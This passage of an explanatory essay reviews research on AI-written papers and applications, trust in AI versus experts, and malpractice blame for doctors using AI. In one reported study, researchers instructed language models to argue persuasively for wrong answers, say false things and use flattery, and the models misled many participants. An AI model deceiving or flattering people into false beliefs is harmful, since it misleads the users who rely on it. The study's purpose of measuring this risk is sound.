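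STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response. Its committee writes in STOC 2027's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each, and STOC 2027's *Submissions* lists 1,665. Authors may use AI, but nobody may be an author on more than five papers. All submissions are public, and each needs a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining the work.

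The five-paper limit reduces the number of papers without separating good authors from bad ones. The video is closer to what Spence's model requires, because making it takes much less effort for someone who understands the proof. The presenter must be a real author, visible on screen, and STOC 2027's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk. That rule is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that the paper is still what it mainly evaluates. The rule makes some sense for a conference, whose audience wants speakers who can answer questions, but a bad talk is weak evidence that a theorem is false.

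The computer scientist Lance Fortnow supports checking that authors understand their papers, but worries in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that videos could hurt people who aren't native English speakers and make unconscious bias worse. STOC also again shows reviewers the authors' names, which it had hidden since 2023. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and says names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Huber and colleagues, in the working paper version of their study, called hiding authors' names a minimum requirement for unbiased review.

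STOC's reviewers will therefore see more names just as they can infer less about an author from a polished paper, which gives them more reason to rely on reputation. They can still check a proof, and they may use AI to help. Names can probably influence whether they find the result interesting more than whether they think it is correct.

### Applications that anyone can write

Job applications have the same problem. In *AI and hiring*, Hempton (2026) explains that his investment firm used to interview everybody with a reasonable claim to a job who had personalised their CV in any way. This was an easy way to test interest when personalising a CV took some effort, but a language model can now personalise one for hundreds of firms.

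In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people compete for short jobs. Before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay more for workers who had tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they weren't. The researchers then used a signalling model to simulate a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

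Employers who stop trusting applications may turn to status. Itai Ashlagi, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues modelled this in a September 2026 draft, which Leng Mou (2026) summarises in Chinese. Firms in the model see a noisy application and decide whether to pay for a proper evaluation. As applications become less informative, firms rely more on work experience, and newcomers who would have been good at the job lose the most.

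Suppose a firm interviews only applicants with at least a 30% chance of suiting a job, and that 40% of experienced applicants and 20% of newcomers would suit it. If applications give the right impression 80% of the time, a newcomer with a good application has a 50% chance of being suitable and gets an interview. An experienced applicant with a bad one has a 14% chance and doesn't. If AI cuts the accuracy of applications to 55%, the newcomer's chance falls to 23% and the experienced applicant's rises to 35%. The firm will then interview every experienced applicant and no newcomers. This is rational because experience does predict suitability in this example, but suitable newcomers no longer have any way to show that they are suitable.

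The draft is a theoretical model, so it can't show how often this happens. As a remedy, it suggests adding a cheaper test between the application and the full evaluation, as long as AI can't easily take it for the applicant.

Universities are considering similar changes. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, wants mathematics hiring committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to stay valuable, and to reward those activities. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that several usual signals are weakening at the same time. AI makes it easier to produce papers, and some recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. Authors often disclose how they used AI, but he expects them to word these statements carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees start using them to judge people.

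He recommends a statement by a group of theory faculty, which asks departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example by having the candidate explain them at a blackboard. Such limits already exist. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, writes that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also look at only a few. A limit stops candidates from gaining an advantage just by having more papers, but AI can still help someone write three impressive ones.

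The test of understanding is harder to fake, but it takes up the committee's time. A department with 300 applicants can't watch all of them at a blackboard, so it has to choose whom to invite based on something quicker to check, which could easily be the name of the candidate's university or supervisor. Fortnow suggests that an AI system could interview candidates about their research. This would be the kind of intermediate test needed in the hiring model, one that takes little of the committee's time. He suspects that computer science departments would feel queasy about it.

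## Whom people trust more, a credentialed expert or a machine

The woman with high ferritin has one answer from her doctor and another from an AI assistant, and she doesn't know how often either is wrong. Psychologists studied how people choose between human and automated advice long before chatbots existed, and their two best-known findings seem to contradict each other. One is algorithm aversion, in which people rely on an automated system less than its accuracy warrants. The other is algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they think it came from an automated system rather than a person.

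### Two findings that seem to conflict

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that people often ignore formulas that predict better than they do because they forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. They use an example like this one. A driver leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off, but if her satnav had made the same mistake, she might stop using it.

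In one of five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using facts such as their test scores and work experience. They could also use a statistical model that worked from the same facts. First, some participants made 15 practice predictions and learned how accurate they had been, some saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then bet on either the model or themselves for ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

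The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. But people who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. The result held in a study where 354 people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's, and in two online studies (410 and 1,036 people) that used a different prediction task.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, got what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess somebody's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and let them guess again. Some participants read that the advice was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier guesses. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

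The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

People moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore have moved to 152 or 149. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.42). If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the algorithm's advice would have given it more weight about 62% of the time. The result was similar when people forecast songs' chart positions and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected people to prefer the human advice.

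Both findings can be true. As Logg and her co-authors point out, Dietvorst's participants chose the model more often than a person when they hadn't seen any predictions. They turned against it after seeing it make mistakes, and Logg's participants never saw any mistakes. Other researchers often wrongly cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

Trust in a machine's judgment also depends on whose judgment it is compared with. People usually move only 30% to 35% of the way towards anyone's advice, because they think too highly of their own opinion. When Logg's team had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. A doctor who ignores a program's diagnosis may therefore trust herself too much rather than distrust programs. Experience doesn't seem to cure this. In another of Logg's experiments, national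 security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

People seem more willing to use a machine when they have some control over it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a city would rent out in a given hour, with the help of a model whose average error was 80 bicycles. More people chose to use the model if they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles than if they had to accept them unchanged. Charts showing how the model reached its predictions made no significant difference, although the study could have missed a small effect.

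These experiments compared machines with the participants themselves or with people like them, not with credentialed experts. Logg and colleagues do mention a 2006 study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. They add that this is hard to call a mistake, because it isn't clear how much weight one expert's opinion should get.

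### The same medical advice under different labels

To measure how much a doctor's title affects trust in medical advice, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only the label saying who wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments that did this with 2,280 people. Participants read short exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. The label credited the answers to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or both.

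In the first experiment, people rated the advice as slightly more reliable when they thought a doctor rather than AI had written it (d = 0.28). About 58% of the time, a random reader who thought it came from a doctor would rate it higher than a random reader who thought it came from AI. People also found the advice more empathetic when they thought a doctor had written it, but no easier to understand.

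People rated advice labeled as coming from both AI and a doctor no more reliable than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. This is surprising, given that Americans say in surveys that they want a human to review what medical AI does. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited and checked them, so only the label that mentioned both was accurate. People trusted the advice less under that label than when the researchers credited it to a doctor alone.

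The second experiment also asked people how willing they would be to follow the advice, and they were less willing when AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The label made no clear difference to how many did. About 19% saved the link to the doctor's service, 19% the link to the chatbot and 23% the link to the chatbot with a doctor. Saving a link is a weak test of trust because it takes almost no effort, but it is the only thing in either experiment that participants did for themselves, since all the other measures were ratings of advice to an imaginary patient.

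These results, like those on famous names in peer review, don't show that people were wrong to use the label. A reader who thinks doctors make fewer mistakes than chatbots should trust the same words more if a doctor wrote them.

### Sounding like an expert

Outside experiments, a doctor's advice and a chatbot's usually differ in wording as well as label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the two separately in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote advice on eight money problems, such as credit card debt and emergency savings, in the styles of a neutral AI assistant, a certified financial planner and members of an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation for each problem stayed the same across styles. The 285 American participants saw the advice with a label that matched its style, a label that didn't, or no label.

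Overall, people rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, by between 0.20 and 0.47 standard deviations. With no label, they still preferred it on eight of the ten, with the largest gap, 0.60, on how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Most of the planner's advantage in this experiment therefore came from the writing. Labels also made some difference, particularly for AI-style advice, which people rated 0.47 higher for both fit and overall quality with an expert label than with none.

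The same team's *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) examines more closely how the style and the label each affected the same participants' ratings. The planner's style mainly made advice seem clearer, better reasoned and less likely to cause harm. An expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable, though it also slightly improved people's opinion of the message. An AI label made no significant difference to any of these ratings, so this experiment gives no sign of the penalty Reis and colleagues found in medicine.

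When participants saw all three versions of new advice side by side, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The planner's share was almost the same among people who saw no labels. Only 7% of participants said the source had influenced their ranking, but people often don't know what has influenced them, so this figure is weak evidence of how much the source mattered.

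In the first paper, the researchers suggest that people examine advice more critically when it has an AI label and defer to it more when it has an expert label. The evidence for this is weak. It comes from comparisons that the researchers describe as exploratory, and when they tested in the second paper whether the effect of style depended on the label, they found no sign that it did.

ChatGPT wrote the AI version of the advice, and the researchers, rather than a financial planner, rewrote it by hand in the planner's style and a third style. Participants may have preferred the planner's style partly because a person had worked on the text. Either way, a company could tell its chatbot to write like a planner, which would make the advice sound more expert without making it more accurate.

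### Advisers that are always wrong

People usually talk to a chatbot instead of rating a paragraph it has written, and they may use the same one for months. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. The questions were so hard that people in the first experiment got 49% right, about what guessing would give.

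Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told it to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

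The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the students were unsure about. The third experiment gave this feedback to a randomly chosen portion of its 420 students. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had the much harder task of talking them out of a correct answer they were, on average, 95% sure of.

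The fourth experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, and added human advisers. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in half | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
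| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, people followed an assistant that had been wrong all four times about as readily as one that had always been right. In the third experiment, they followed the bad assistant more, by 48% to 38%, but chance could easily explain that gap. With feedback, people relied less on the bad assistant, though 61% of those in the first experiment still switched to its answer when they were unsure of their own.

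The 67% who switched in the third experiment all gave up a right answer for a wrong one. They had learned that the assistant was right four times in a row, which made them easier to mislead the fifth time. It is normally reasonable to trust a source more after four correct answers, but the researchers had arranged for this record to be misleading. Something similar could happen to a patient whose assistant is excellent on common conditions and poor on rare ones.

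In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the language model had any track record with people, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting these systems and lose that trust only when they find out about mistakes. This fits fairly well with the older finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes. In that study, though, seeing mistakes put people off a good model, while here it protected them from a bad one.

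### Why the conversations were so persuasive

Some participants in the third experiment saw only one line from the assistant, saying which answer was correct without giving reasons. Only 17% of them switched on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with it. So the arguments caused much of the switching, even though they supported a false answer.

Whether sound arguments persuaded people more than unsound ones depended on how sure people already were. Across the four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. For an unsure person, being persuaded was therefore almost no evidence that the assistant was right. Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion after reading Velikovsky. Confidence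 was not a reliable defence, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Among the tactics the assistant used to open conversations, only flattery was associated with success. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so this doesn't prove that it works.

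### Machines against human advisers

Across all five conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Nobody told them whether their adviser was a person or an AI. But 94% of those who talked to the language model guessed correctly that it was an AI, so mistaking it for a person doesn't explain the higher agreement.

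These human advisers were other participants recruited online, not professionals like doctors or financial planners, and the researchers often made them argue for an answer they had themselves rejected. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One said, for example, that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Their messages were also much shorter, typically 56 characters compared with the model's 237. A physics teacher would presumably have done much better.

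Having been right every time rather than half the time raised the language model's success in the last conversation from 55% to 90%, but made no significant difference for the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers explained their answers so poorly that they got little credit for being right. If so, a patient who has seen both records could still choose a chatbot over an expert who is usually right, and right more often than the chatbot, but explains things badly.

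### What people say and what they do

Participants' opinions of the assistants were often sounder than their decisions about whether to follow them. In the first experiment, people who had learned that their assistant was wrong four times in a row rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, people correctly said that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they had been equally willing to switch to any assistant's answer.

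The label experiments should be read with caution because they mostly measure what people say. Reis's participants said they would be less willing to follow advice from AI, and many people would probably tell a pollster the same. But they might well go along with a chatbot after it had spent five minutes explaining why it was right. On present evidence, people often follow the machine when they talk to it, even though they tend to favour the expert when they rate advice.

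However, that pattern comes from combining different studies. The ratings are about medicine and money, where people may care who is responsible, while the conversations were about physics puzzles, and Jones's participants earned nothing for getting them right. The assistants were also instructed to mislead them, which commercial chatbots normally aren't. To settle the matter, an experiment would have real doctors and a language model advise people about the same medical decisions, and tell only some of those people the true source of the advice.

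The woman with high ferritin is most like the people in the second experiment, because she is unsure of the answer and won't find out soon whether the advice was right. If she discusses the result with the assistant tonight, she will probably believe its advice, and she would be almost as likely to believe it if it were wrong.

### Noticing mistakes without being told the answer

People judge advice better when they have something to compare it with. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed people a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o. Some of the AI versions were accurate, and in others the researchers had changed medical details in three places. In experiments with 338 students and 563 online workers, people trusted the accurate versions more.

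People who habitually relied on AI trusted its versions more overall, and the mistakes affected their trust less. Putting key passages in bold didn't help anyone. The researchers measured people's habits but didn't change them, so using AI a lot may not have made anyone less careful. Careless readers may use it more. Everyone could check the AI's versions directly on the same screen, but the people most used to AI seem to have done so the least.

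Training might help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had been to university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which could be wrong, and could change their answer.

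The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which they take as a sign of algorithm aversion. That figure probably greatly overstates people's aversion because, judging by the number of rounds counted, they seem to have included rounds where the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected its advice.

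The cadets' training may not explain why they did better. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at the task itself. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this, but the sample was too small to rule out that the cadets rejected bad advice mainly because they could see for themselves that it was bad.

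The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5% of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1%). How well tested the adviser was made more difference. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. Both descriptions had little effect on the public's answers.

Asking whether an adviser has been tested is a better habit than asking whether it is human. In this experiment, though, the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation would be correct, so the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets knew about the testing only from a sentence in the instructions, and a supplier could write the same sentence about a system that nobody outside the company had tested.

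## Who gets blamed for following, rejecting or using AI

A doctor who gets advice from an AI system has to decide whether it is right, and may also wonder who will be blamed if the patient comes to harm. The saying "nobody ever got fired for buying IBM" suggests making the conventional choice, since people rarely blame anyone for that. But AI can make it unclear which choice is conventional. If the hospital's own system recommends an unusual treatment, the doctor has to go against either the system or normal practice.

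### An unusual dose of chemotherapy

In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen suggested that American law might discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours doctors who give standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the idea on members of the public, since American malpractice trials usually have lay juries.

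Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely used an approved AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a dose five times as high. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implied a lower risk of liability.

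Tobia and colleagues compared the ratings with four models of how jurors might judge the doctor:

- **Follow the AI:** jurors excuse a doctor who did what the system recommended, whatever the dose.
- **Follow standard care:** jurors excuse a doctor who gave the standard dose, whatever the system recommended. This was how Price and his co-authors understood the law.
- **Follow both:** each of these counts in the doctor's favour, so the safest doctor is one who accepts a standard recommendation.
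- **Discretion:** neither matters much, because jurors leave such decisions to doctors.

The follow-both model fitted best. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at German academic hospitals. The doctors stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. The paper came out in September 2026, but the answers date from 2023 and 2024.

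| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

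In 2020, following the system added 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose added only 0.68. So Americans cared more about whether the doctor had followed the hospital's software than about whether the dose was standard. In 2023, the two effects were 0.42 and 0.29. The pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the penalty for rejecting advice to give the standard dose shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two surveys may have reached different sorts of people.

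When the system recommended the unusual dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. The test for this was lenient because it counted any difference under half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the Americans, that was about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice, but the actual difference in their ratings was only 0.13. Doctors in this position can cite the software if they accept the advice or normal practice if they reject it, and the two seem to protect them about equally well.

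The German doctors were the most lenient, and they rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues think the follow-both model fits them too. The follow-the-AI model seems to fit at least as well, because the standard dose did not clearly matter to them. But only about 62 doctors read each version, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

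Both experiments described a system that the hospital already used by default. A doctor who had typed the case into a chatbot at home might get much less protection. Neither experiment described a doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether buying such a system increases a hospital's legal risk.

The ratings also apply to cases where harm has already happened, while a doctor has to decide beforehand. Suppose a doctor is fairly sure that a standard recommendation is wrong for her patient. Following it has a 20% chance of causing harm, and if it does, she has a 30% chance of being liable. Rejecting it has a 5% chance of causing harm, with a 60% chance of liability if it does. Her risk of being liable is therefore 6% if she follows the advice and 3% if she rejects it. Jurors' preference for doctors who follow AI would push her towards the wrong treatment only if she was less sure of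 her own judgment.

### Overruling a correct warning

Radiologists use software that flags possible problems on scans. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults to act as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something. One case, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, involved a stroke patient with bleeding in the brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

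The difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance in groups of this size, but the rise to 75% is large. Whether it gives radiologists a reason to avoid AI depends on how often they overrule it when it is right. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 100 bleeds, every one of which leads to a lawsuit. On these figures, she would lose 56 of the cases. If an AI system flags 80 of those bleeds, and she accepts 60 of the warnings and overrules 20, she would lose 15 of the 20 cases over warnings she overruled and 10 of the 20 over bleeds that both she and the AI missed, 25 in total. She would have to overrule more than 61 of the 80 correct warnings before the system made her legal position worse.

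The pressure comes when she disagrees with a warning. Ordering another scan protects her even if she is confident the warning is false, which makes it a defensive decision. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, says that patients then go through anxiety and unnecessary tests, and that healthcare becomes more expensive for everyone.

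Jurors were more forgiving when they knew how often the system was wrong. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when participants were told the system's false omission rate, the proportion of its all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it doesn't. That would explain why they forgave a radiologist who contradicted the system, but it doesn't obviously explain why they forgave one who agreed with it. If the rate was low, participants may instead have concluded that a bleed the system missed must have been hard to see. A defence lawyer can use the false omission rate only if somebody has measured it.

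A change in routine may also reduce blame. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient. When the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) thought so.

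The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the second reading improved the defence without helping this patient. Reading twice could still help other patients, because a first reading made without the AI is an independent opinion. But reading every scan twice takes time, and a hospital might require it mainly for legal protection. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce blame when the AI also missed the problem.

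### What people think of professionals who use AI

Jurors in these experiments judged doctors whose hospitals had already adopted AI. People choosing a doctor seem to prefer one who doesn't mention using it. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some said the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration.

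Participants rated their willingness to make an appointment at 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, and about 3.15 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis or treatment. They also thought doctors who used AI were slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, which fits the same researchers' earlier finding that people gave medical advice lower ratings when it had an AI label. Even administrative use lowered the ratings, though it might give a doctor more time with patients. Mentioning AI in an advertisement may have made it seem more central to the doctor's work than it was. Patients might not mind as much if they heard about it during an appointment.

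Office workers who use AI can expect similar judgments. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in more detail. In one, 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help, and rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups.

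In another experiment, 1,718 people chose between job candidates and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed. People who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to choose candidates who used it daily. In the final experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. Participants knew very little about these imaginary employees, and Reif thinks the effect may be weaker among people who have worked together.

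In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers to judge identical computer code. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI. This may be fair, because code that somebody wrote alone is better evidence of their ability. But the penalty was larger for women and older workers, which is much harder to justify.

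These penalties may fade. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI tools become standard, whether someone uses them becomes a weaker clue about that person. In Reif's experiments, frequent AI users were already less likely to call other users lazy.

### Ignoring good advice to look capable

Professionals who expect to be judged for using AI may use it less, even when it would improve their work. Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred images. After answering, each worker saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. The workers knew that the system was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist then scored them, and those with higher scores had a better chance of a second job at double the pay.

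Workers who knew the specialist would see only how many final answers they got right switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of the images and got 79.1% right. Those who knew the specialist would also see how often they switched did so on 26.2% and got 76.4% right. Both groups would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation.

This should have been unnecessary, because workers were told that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task, again with AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork made no difference either. Some later explained that this raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using AI less.

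Workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. They could choose one quality for their public review to emphasise, and 26% chose confidence in their own judgment when they expected the review to reveal how much they had relied on AI, compared with 12% when it wasn't going to.

Their fears were realistic. Almog asked rehired workers to score one another, and they could earn money by picking a partner who would do well in the next job. They marked a colleague down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. Needing help should have mattered much less than it did, because the partner would have the same help in the next job. The preference had some basis, since if two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably needed less help.

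People react this way even with no job at stake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that offered 220 people a bonus based only on correct answers. All of them had a short video call with a researcher afterwards, and half knew that the researcher would compare their AI use with the average. To make a better impression on the researcher, that half followed the AI on fewer images, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. Their accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% for the other half, which lowered their chance of a bonus.

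### Having somebody else to blame

A human adviser can share the blame for a bad result. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant who needed help with a report. The consultant saw whether others at the firm usually asked a senior analyst or used an AI tool, then did one or the other. The client was disappointed, and participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would regret the decision.

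If the consultant had asked the analyst, average regret was about 3.2, whether or not that was normal at the firm. If the consultant had used AI, it was about 3.9 when using AI was normal and 4.3 when it wasn't. The herding model, in which managers copy their peers, predicts that failure is easier to bear when others fail too. Here that was true only for those who used AI, and even when AI was normal, their average regret was higher than that of people who had gone against custom by asking the analyst.

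Participants' explanations suggest why. Some of those who had gone against custom by asking the analyst blamed the analyst, and people generally blamed the technology less than they blamed a human adviser. The experiment measured the regret participants imagined feeling over a choice already made for them in the story, so it can't show how harshly a real manager would treat the consultant.

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of medicine, law, journalism or public services. One interviewee from the legal field said that some suppliers now offer to cover law firms' losses from chatbot errors, but that clients still hold the lawyer solely responsible. Such cover protects the firm's money better than the lawyer's reputation. The same interviewee said it had become a little shameful to use ChatGPT for legal work at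 all.

Fear of blame could lead judges either to avoid AI or to follow it. Another participant said that judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could hurt them in a later election. Almog's earlier paper cites evidence from Alex Albright that an algorithm's recommendation may protect a judge's reputation after a visible mistake. If a judge releases somebody on the recommendation of a court's official algorithm and that person commits another crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. Having asked a private chatbot would be much harder to defend.

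### Following, refusing or hiding

The incentive to follow AI is probably strongest when an employer has installed the system, its advice matches normal practice and it keeps a record of disagreements. All the malpractice experiments support this, but they can't show how many real verdicts would change. Even the American doctor who rejected standard advice in 2023 scored above the middle of the scale, so participants leaned towards calling the decision reasonable. Participants also didn't hear expert witnesses argue for each side, as a jury would. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers' guesses about how a jury would decide affect the settlement.

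Concern about appearances gives people some reason to refuse a good tool, but they usually use it anyway. When the AI disagreed with Almog's freelancers, they accepted its answer 64% of the time in private and 56% of the time when the specialist could see. Still, a loss of two or three percentage points in accuracy would matter a lot in reading scans. The effect could also be larger for doctors, who may care more about their reputation for good judgment than people labelling blurred photographs do, but we can't tell from these experiments.

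People who hide their AI use avoid both the embarrassment of being seen to use it and the loss of accuracy from not using it, unless someone finds out. In Reif's first experiment, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work, and those who imagined using AI said they would be less willing to disclose it. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business also warns, in *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, that the penalty for using AI can lead employees to conceal it. Concealment is easy with a chatbot on a personal phone but almost impossible with a hospital system that logs every recommendation.

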